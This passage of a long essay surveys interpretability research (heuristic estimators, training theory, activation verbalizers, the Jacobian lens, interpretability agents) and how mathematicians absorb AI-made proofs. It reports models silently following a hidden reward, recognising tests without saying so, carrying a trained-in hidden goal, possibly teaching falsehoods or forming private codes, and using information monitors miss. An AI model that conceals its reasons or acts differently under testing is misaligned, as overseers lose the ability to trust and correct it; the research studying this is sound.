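where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average and $\kappa[X,Y]$ is the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. Let $X$ be 1 when the first neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and define $Y$ in the same way for the second. With $\kappa$ presumed to be zero, they fire together on 0.000001 of inputs. The shared feature makes $\kappa$ equal to 0.000999, which brings the total to 0.001. Similar terms, called higher cumulants, describe connections among three or more quantities that no pair reveals.

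Heuristic arguments are attractive for safety because they use a network's weights to estimate how likely such rare events are, when finding just one could take millions of tests. They can also assume that small unexplained errors cancel out, as they usually do, while a compact proof would have to assume that they add up. But new evidence can overturn a heuristic argument, so it can't guarantee anything.

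The method would fail if networks could have striking properties for no discoverable reason. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture says this doesn't happen in one kind of system. For example, a circuit made of random reversible logic gates might turn 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The circuit should therefore have about a thousand such cases, and the chance of it having none is around $e^{-1024}$. If a circuit nevertheless has none, surely something about its design explains why.

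The conjecture makes this precise for circuits with $3n$ bits and strings of $n$ zeros. Under the conjecture, there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice, and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice makes the program accept, but for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as the explanation, but it needn't be a proof, since the program may wrongly accept a few circuits. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

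Even if the conjecture is true, people might not be able to understand the explanation. "Reasonably short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and only the program has to be able to use the advice. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because heuristic arguments might work for networks that have no compact explanation people could follow. Heuristic arguments would then help with the purposes behind the first premise but not with the third, since people would know how likely a disaster was without knowing why.

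### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. ARC hopes this is possible because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. In its average-case form, the conjecture is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling on random networks with that architecture.

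Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), using simple layered networks with random weights. They estimated a network's average output over random inputs. Sampling does this by running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs. Their method starts from the known averages and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer in turn changes them, up to the output, without running the network on any input. More precise versions also track higher cumulants.

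Given the same amount of computation, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four such layers. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked connections among four neurons at a time. The researchers proved that for any fixed depth, their method outperforms sampling if the layers are wide enough, at least for the smooth activation functions their theorems cover.

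The results for rare events matter more for safety. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Most batches of that size would contain no such event.

Wu and colleagues' largest networks had twelve hidden layers and about 850,000 weights, all of them random. The neurons in a random network, like the molecules in an ideal gas, are interchangeable and nearly independent, so presuming independence is a very good start. Training creates the dependencies that this presumption ignores. The researchers also used their method to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the small network's weights stopped being random. They expect that handling trained networks will require information about how training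 produced the weights, which would help separate the learned structure from the remaining noise.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. This supports the broader principle, but the test that matters is still whether the approach works on trained networks. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the basic algorithm behind the approach dates from 2022, but ARC found the details that made it accurate only after setting out to beat sampling. Progress therefore required a demanding test as well as a new concept.

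### Theories of training

Other theorists study how training shapes a network instead of analyzing the parts of the finished network. Simon and colleagues call this work "learning mechanics" and expect it to develop much as branches of physics did, through solvable examples, the limit of infinitely large networks, and simple laws about aggregate quantities.

One such law concerns how sharply the error curves around the current weights. If the error along one direction is $\tfrac12 s x^2$, where $s$ is the curvature and $x$ the distance from the minimum, a training step of size $\eta$ replaces $x$ with

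$$x-\eta s x=(1-\eta s)\,x.$$

When $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Yet when networks train on all their data at each step, the curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there without training breaking down. With a step size of 0.01, for example, the curvature settles near 200. Theorists have since explained that the growing oscillations bring the curvature back down by pushing the weights towards regions where the error curves less.

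Another group of results is already useful to engineers. The best step size for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one, so developers used to search for it by expensive trial and error. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to adjust the initial weights and step sizes with width so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Developers can then find that setting on a small model and use it for a full-size one.

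The best-known laws about totals are scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers add data, weights or computing power. The part of the error that more data can remove is roughly proportional to $D^{-\alpha}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, halving this part would take about 1,000 times as much data. For years people could measure $\alpha$ but not predict it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two words (or pieces of words) fades as they get further apart, and how much a longer passage reduces the uncertainty about the next word. The formula has no adjustable numbers, and its predictions closely matched the results of training language models from scratch on two collections of text.

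This resembles the step from measuring the gas law to deriving it. Scaling laws and step-size rules also apply to much larger systems than compact proofs or heuristic arguments have handled, including full-size language models. But they describe averages over a model's whole performance, so even a very precise value of $\alpha$ would not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

*How are linear representations learned* (2026) gives exact solutions for how concepts inside a model come to lie along straight directions during training, but only for simplified networks. In real networks, this process can temporarily reverse and usually stops well short of perfect alignment. Removing some nonlinear steps, a change based on the theory, made linear probes work better on new data in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. With a fuller theory of this kind, researchers might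 know when causal abstraction can rely on linear maps.

### Physics or biology

There may be no compact theory of what a trained network does, just as no equation with a few variables predicts how a liver works. Evolution kept whatever helped an animal's ancestors survive, and biologists have had to discover the results organ by organ. Training similarly keeps whatever reduces the error. Simon and colleagues partly accept the comparison, since they call interpretability the biology of deep learning and their own subject its physics. They also note that nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why people turned to neural networks.

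Researchers have evidence that networks are not entirely haphazard. Networks with different designs, training data and even types of input often develop similar representations, and the similarity tends to increase as the models improve. In physics, when very different materials behave alike, the explanation usually depends only on what they have in common, and the same might be true of networks. But how similar two networks appear depends on how one measures similarity. Similarity also doesn't guarantee a mathematical theory. Biologists have no formula for the eye, even though octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes because both had to form images from light.

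The comparison with organisms is most convincing for the contents of a language model. Much of what a model learns is a huge collection of particular facts and habits, and the counting argument about short descriptions applies to these however good the theory is. The comparison is less convincing for how training produces mechanisms. A proof by He and colleagues shows that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron in a small network that does addition. A general principle can therefore sometimes predict which mechanisms will form. Simon and colleagues hope that theories of training will do for networks what evolution did for biology, which is to make sense of a great many details while predicting few of them.

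If networks are like organisms, the third premise holds in a weaker form. New mathematics could still extend what people understand, but it would guide the detailed work instead of replacing it. Sickle-cell disease is an example from medicine. The genetic code fits on a single page and explains how one wrong letter in a gene can change a protein. But the code doesn't show which protein is faulty in these patients, or where the fault is. Vernon Ingram found it in the 1950s by breaking haemoglobin into fragments and comparing patients' fragments with those from healthy people.

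## AI systems as explainers and as instruments of thought

If theory can only guide the study of trained networks, someone still has to examine the details, and a large model has too many for people to get through. AI systems can do much of this work, but what people gain from it depends on the results they receive.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two uses of computers. In "cognitive outsourcing", a person hands over a problem and receives an answer, such as a forecast of the temperature in Tokyo in five days. In "cognitive transformation", the person acquires new things to think with. For example, Descartes showed in 1637 how to describe shapes with equations, and anyone who learned the method could apply it to new shapes without consulting him. Outsourcing can be very useful, but only transformation extends comprehension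 in the way the third premise requires.

### Tools that change how people think

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, calculated firing tables for artillery. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that computers could instead augment human intellect by responding to people as they worked on a problem. Carter and Nielsen build on this idea, and think that the objects and operations in a good interface eventually become part of how its users think. Someone who knows the image editor Photoshop well can think of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, which nobody could have thought before the program had clone stamps and layers.

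Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. It contains a network that turns 40 numbers into the 4,096 pixels of a character, which it learned to do from more than 50,000 fonts. To make fonts bolder, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The program averages the 40 numbers for each group and takes the difference,

$$b = \bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

Adding some multiple of $b$ to the numbers for any other font makes that font bolder. If each font had two numbers instead of 40, and the bold fonts averaged (6, 2) and the ordinary ones (3, 2), $b$ would be (3, 0). Adding half of $b$ to a font at (1, 4) would move it to (2.5, 4), and adding all of $b$ would move it to (4, 4). Anthropic's researchers used the same arithmetic on activations when they made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise tests.

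When the font tool makes a capital A bold, it keeps the small triangle at the top open by lowering the bar and thickening the inner edges less than the outer ones. This works better than simply thickening every stroke, which would fill the triangle in. Professional designers do the same to make the letter easier to read, but nobody programmed the rule into the tool. A user can accept the bold A and leave the job to the tool, but one who notices what happened to the triangle has learned a design principle and can apply it when drawing by hand.

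Carter and Nielsen admit that their tool leaves such principles for users to discover, and would prefer an interface that displayed them. They also warn that a model can learn false principles. In some models of faces, adding a smile makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

They expect the most valuable tools to seem strange at first. At a 1948 workshop, Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of how light and matter interact. The audience was mystified and preferred Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists later found the diagrams more powerful. An explanation that people find easy immediately may therefore add little to what they can think.

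### Microscope AI

Carter and Nielsen's work influenced a more ambitious proposal, which Nick Cammarata named "microscope AI". Developers would train a system to predict data rather than to act in the world, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with that knowledge. evhub illustrates Olah's version of the idea with Google Translate. People normally use it to get translations, but using it as a microscope would give them access to everything it has learned about languages.

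One attraction of a microscope is safety, because it doesn't have to give advice, and a system that gives advice could learn to choose its words for their effect on the listener. But a commenter on evhub's post points out that developers still have to train the microscope to produce some output, such as the next word of a text, so the training itself has to be safe.

Olah doubts that microscopes could compete with systems that act directly, and does not count on them. They also work only if people can read what a network has learned, which is the difficulty they were supposed to help with. The best precedent so far is in chess, where Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero's activations and grandmasters apparently learned some of them. People will need help from machines even to read larger networks.

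### Agents that form and test hypotheses

Automated interpretability uses AI systems to describe and test the inner parts of other AI systems. Agents already write labels for individual neurons, as they did for the Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It is harder to explain what each part of a circuit contributes to the whole.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE to explain circuits. One of its test cases is a small transformer that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the text "x a x x" it should output 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. One group of neurons marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks.

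HyVE receives a few inputs and outputs and a list of the parts in the circuit, but not what they do. For each part it works through three steps:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the part, and might see that the neurons are active only at an x.
2. It proposes a hypothesis, such as "these neurons mark every x".
3. It plans an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, such as replacing the part's output with its output for another text, and runs it. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE returns to the second step.

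The researchers tested it on 84 small transformers with 163 parts in total. Other researchers had trained these transformers to follow known programs, so the right answers were available. Two of the models under test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the written descriptions. Each description received the lower of its two grades, partly to stop either model from favouring its own work.

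| Measure | Gemini | Claude | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts assigned to the right one of five categories | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 wrong, 0.5 partly right, 1 right) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task it identified | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Runs of its code that finished without an error | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |

The score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 parts belong to a single category and an agent that always chose it would score 44 per cent. In the second row, even the best descriptions were on average only a little better than partly right. The stronger models usually began with a sensible hypothesis but failed to test it properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. Better models may well overcome these faults. HyVE also did fairly well on a circuit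 that adds three numbers in Llama 3, an ordinary language model, and the version based on Claude correctly explained 8 of its 10 parts.

Ordinary models have no verified explanations to check against, so researchers often compare an agent's explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for six well-studied circuits. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran about 14 experiments or other queries for each part of a circuit, and its explanations came fairly close to those of the human experts. But the same model did about as well when given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one go. It had apparently memorised at least one of the published explanations, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

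The experts were sometimes wrong, too. One published analysis describes an attention head as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts and found that the previous word (or piece of a word) received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. They propose testing such descriptions without an expert, by checking whether parts described as having the same function can replace each other in the network.

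Other groups are automating the whole process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to find features and another to explain them and test the explanations.

### Putting activations into words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input in place of a word and writes a description of them. Researchers can train one by giving it activations from texts with known properties and asking it questions about those properties, such as which language the text is in.

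A verbalizer's descriptions may come from its own general knowledge rather than from the model it describes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that strong results on a common test of verbalizers were possible without any access to the inside of the model being described. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has revealed anything about the other model beyond what was in that model's input. When the two models had different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge.

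Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a second network, the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains why: nobody knows what an activation means, so nobody can mark the description directly. If $h$ is the original list of activations and $z$ is the description, training tries to reduce

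$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild $h$. The researchers report the result as the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

Both networks begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, so the researchers train it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding descriptions that help the reconstructor.

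This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and the two networks could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The verbalizer still invents many details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no similar record of what the model "thinks", so they don't know how often the verbalizer's claims about that are invented.

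Researchers can edit a description of a model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to Claude's own activations, and Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have done more than make certain words more likely. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

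Descriptions have also helped in safety audits. Researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised it was being tested. They found such signs in 4 per cent of transcripts from real programming sessions, and in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests. In 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In another test, Claude wrote that it was suspicious more often than the descriptions showed signs of suspicion, so the method can miss suspicions that the model states openly.

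Describing one activation takes about 500 words or pieces of words, so covering more than a small part of a long transcript is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens gives up sentences for something cheaper and harder to embellish. For any point in a model's computation, it produces a ranked list of words that the activations there tend to make the model say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how researchers calculate it:

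1. They run the model on a text and work out how a small change to each activation $h$ in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same word and every later one. These effects form a grid of numbers, known in mathematics as a Jacobian.
2. They average the grids over many positions in 1,000 texts, to get one grid $J$ for each layer.
3. To read new activations, they multiply them by $J$ and apply the model's own last step, which turns the final activations into a score for each word.

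The averaging matters because, in a single text, an internal representation of spiders might make the model more likely to output "eight". Over many texts, effects specific to one text mostly cancel out, leaving the general tendency to output "spider".

The lens often shows steps that never appear in the answer. Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Each word also corresponds to a direction in the activations, so researchers can replace one concept with another. If the activations contain 0.9 of the "France" direction and 0.1 of the "China" direction, they exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone:

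$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - 0.8\,v_{\text{France}} + 0.8\,v_{\text{China}}.$$

They made this exchange in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. This suggests that several parts of the network use the same representation of the country.

In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens before the exchange. The model may have used a representation that doesn't match any single word, or worked out the answer in a way the lens can't show.

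The lens did better on questions with a hidden step. For example, the model answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representations changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements succeeded 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Sutter and colleagues showed that a swap can control an answer without revealing how the model normally finds it, so these successes need further support. Some comes from timing, since swapping the hidden step works in earlier layers than swapping the answer. The researchers also found directions for the hidden steps by another method and split each into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variation, but swapping it changed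 61 per cent of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when they held the first part fixed.

Other computations don't use the representations that the lens shows. After reading a Spanish passage, a model whose internal representation of "Spanish" had been swapped for "French" said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An overseer who relied on the lens could therefore miss information that the model was using.

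The lens also can't show how concepts are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify what has eight of what. Some lists make no sense, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers.

### A model that teaches

With all these methods, people or agents inspect a model that takes no active part in explaining itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using the model as a teacher. In agentic interpretability, the model tracks what its listener knows and misunderstands over a long conversation, and uses this to help the listener predict and understand the model.

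They base this on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. Their examples are all hypothetical. In one, a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. A language model with AlphaZero's knowledge could choose puzzles at the right level, answer the player's questions, and coin a word for a strategy that humans have not named. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had only examples, with no explanation.

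To score the lesson, let $f$ be a function that gives the right label for a case, such as whether the model would refuse a request $x_i$. The student predicts a label $\hat c_i$ for each of $n$ new cases, and the score is the proportion that match:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \hat c_i = f(x_i)\}.$$

If the model refuses only 10 requests in 100, somebody who always predicts that it will comply scores 90 per cent, so a useful test needs a balanced set of cases. It also needs a comparison group that studied examples without the teacher. The test should use answers that the model gave before the lesson, because the model could otherwise change its behaviour to match its explanation. Where nobody can look up the right label, Kim and colleagues would measure performance on a practical task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

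Evaluation is difficult because each lesson varies with the student's replies. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students during development. This is cheap, but people may still be unable to learn a concept that one language model can teach another.

A model's explanations of itself may also be wrong. Language models often can't accurately explain why they succeed at one task and fail at another, and a deceptive model could teach something false on purpose. Kim and colleagues accept that other methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also imagine an "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's internals while it explains what is happening, and check whether the explanation matches the changes. This would make deception harder, but it relies on the researchers knowing what their changes did.

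### Checking an explainer nobody understands

An obvious objection is that using one model to explain another only moves the problem, because people then have two models they don't understand. A third model brought in to explain the second would also need explaining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their verbalizer is a black box and might infer things the activations don't contain.

The objection would be decisive if people had to accept every explanation on trust, but an explanation can also lead them to evidence they can check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to suspect the training data. Whether or not the verbalizer is reliable, they had direct evidence of a fault once they found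 examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

A check on an explanation is more useful the more independent it is of the explainer. Rebuilding the activations is a rather weak check, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor were trained together. A different method can be a stronger check because it can make different mistakes. In one case, Claude reported the right answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method that traces causes through the network supported this.

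Tests with planted answers are more independent still. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and verbalizer descriptions helped an auditing agent find it without the training documents that had made earlier contests of this kind easier. Interventions are also valuable because they provide evidence from the original model's behavior. The Jacobian lens avoids part of the problem because it is a fixed calculation, with no second language model that could invent an explanation. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company also invited outside experts to comment on the lens, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Commentary can expose a bad argument, but other groups are more likely to find errors in the experiments by repeating them on open models.

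Such checks are much better at catching false claims than omissions. An explainer can leave out the most important fact even when every statement it makes passes and its reconstruction score is high. The part of a model's activations that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their variation, yet it had most of the influence on what the model could report. A description could in principle capture 80 per cent of the variation and miss that part entirely. Outside checks can therefore stop the regress for a particular claim, such as "the model has recognised this test", but not for the claim that a model is hiding nothing.

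### Whether a correct summary gives understanding

If the verbalizer's summary is correct, someone who reads that the model has taken the user for a Russian speaker learns a fact about the computation, but can't yet do much with it. The researchers who found the mistranslated examples could do more, because their explanation accounts for similar switches into Arabic, Korean, Chinese and Spanish, and implies that correcting the data should help. They understood the fault by de Regt's criterion, since they could see what followed from the explanation without running the model. They started from the summary and reached this understanding by connecting it to how training works.

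One can test whether somebody has understood by taking the explainer away and asking them about new cases, as Kim and colleagues would. An overseer who has read a thousand correct summaries but can't predict anything about the next case has left the understanding to the explainer. That may be good enough for a routine decision, much as people act on a doctor's diagnosis, but not for deciding which summaries to doubt.

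The new methods are also likely to work best for ideas people already have. The verbalizer starts by imitating ordinary English summaries, and the lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. An unfamiliar concept might appear as a vague phrase or a list of unrelated words. A busy reader would take this for noise and, unlike Feynman's audience in 1948, would have no one to keep explaining the idea.

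## How mathematicians come to understand proofs made by AI

Mathematicians now have a lot of AI work that nobody has explained to them. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that people had been trying to prove for decades, and mathematicians have been trying to learn from the results. Their effort is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a community can absorb work it could not have produced.

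The test covers only what AI systems produce, and a proof is easier to understand than the network that produced it. Every step of a proof follows rules that people chose, in terms that people defined, and a program can confirm that the proof is correct. A network's weights have none of these advantages. If mathematicians couldn't absorb the proofs, there would be little hope of understanding the networks. If they can, this supports the third premise in general, because it means people can learn things that a machine found first, but it doesn't show whether anyone can explain the weights.

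### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them, which nobody could have done by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted this proof was relying partly on an experiment, since the evidence for the crucial step was the result of a computer run. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide which proofs to accept, reports that a second team found a simpler computer proof in 1997. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify.

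Gonthier's version largely answered the worry about reliability. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston had argued that mathematicians produce human understanding. He thought the controversy had little to do with reliability, because people who disliked the four-colour proof mostly believed the theorem but still wanted to know why it was true. Mathematicians still have no short explanation, fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof.

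Thurston also described proving theorems faster than other people could absorb them. In the 1970s he solved many problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they expected him to finish it, although plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought.

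### What a proof checker leaves open

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and estimate very roughly that each result cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs, so readers mostly had to work out the ideas from the finished text.

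Many of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, which requires every definition and step to be written in a strict formal language. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a carelessly written formula can express a different theorem from the one its author intended.

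Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how far to trust such proofs, reports that around 45 per cent of the papers have some Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 42 per cent with a complete formal proof. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted on a social network for mathematicians (theHigherGeometer, 2026), 290 of the theorems came with code, but in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

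OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Readers began by sorting the papers. By 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a page on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, had arranged 188 of them into 103 groups of related results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, reports that more than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", and that making sense of the release will take years. One person who spent two weeks on each paper in the release would need nearly 28 years. Many people can share the work, but each paper needs readers from its own specialism, and some specialisms have only a few people. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve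 the exposition in future releases.

### Digesting a result

Mathematicians sometimes speak of digesting a result, which means working through it until they can see why it holds and what else they could do with it. Terence Tao called a July 2026 post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another by polynomial formulas, such as

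$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches a small area or volume near each point. This map has determinant 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2, v)$, undoes it. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. A map that sends two points to the same place can't have an inverse, so one can check a counterexample by multiplying out a determinant and finding two such points.

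By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. Multiplying out the determinant shows that the terms cancel and leave a constant. Digesting the counterexample also means explaining why they cancel and how somebody could have thought of the formulas.

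Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams went further with a proof, published in October, about how fast computers can solve two problems. The first, called 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The second is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ places. The best known methods took roughly $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and much of the theory of algorithms assumed that nobody could lower these exponents. The proof lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, so researchers are mainly interested in why the exponents could be lowered at all.

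An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Their changes are better evidence of understanding than checking the proof would be, because strengthening a proof usually requires seeing which steps were looser than necessary.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers in a standard way. Its zeros, the values of $s$ where it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, except the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2.

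On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

Checking the proof took about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release, and that by 19:05 an independently written kernel had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had vetted it long before anyone had a proof. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept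 a false theorem. This matters because, as Xena mentions, Lean itself had recently had a bug that affected its soundness.

The code was nearly unreadable. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the files contained any comments. But the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain. Much less of the proof is therefore new than its length suggests.

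Volunteers tried to shorten the code by automatically deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. This removed at most about 8 per cent, and the result never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The readable edition is about four times as long, which suggests that length in bits is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand.

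Nobody knows how long a full proof on paper would be. Jay estimates just under 1,300 pages for the compact edition, assuming that the original code corresponded to 250,000 pages. But Alpöge later called the 250,000 figure a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and the true length was about 60,000 pages. The same calculation then gives about 310 pages, though compact code probably packs more mathematics into each line.

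### What people have understood so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into 14 components and explains the overall plan. Let $\Lambda(n)$ be $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. The proof works with sums like

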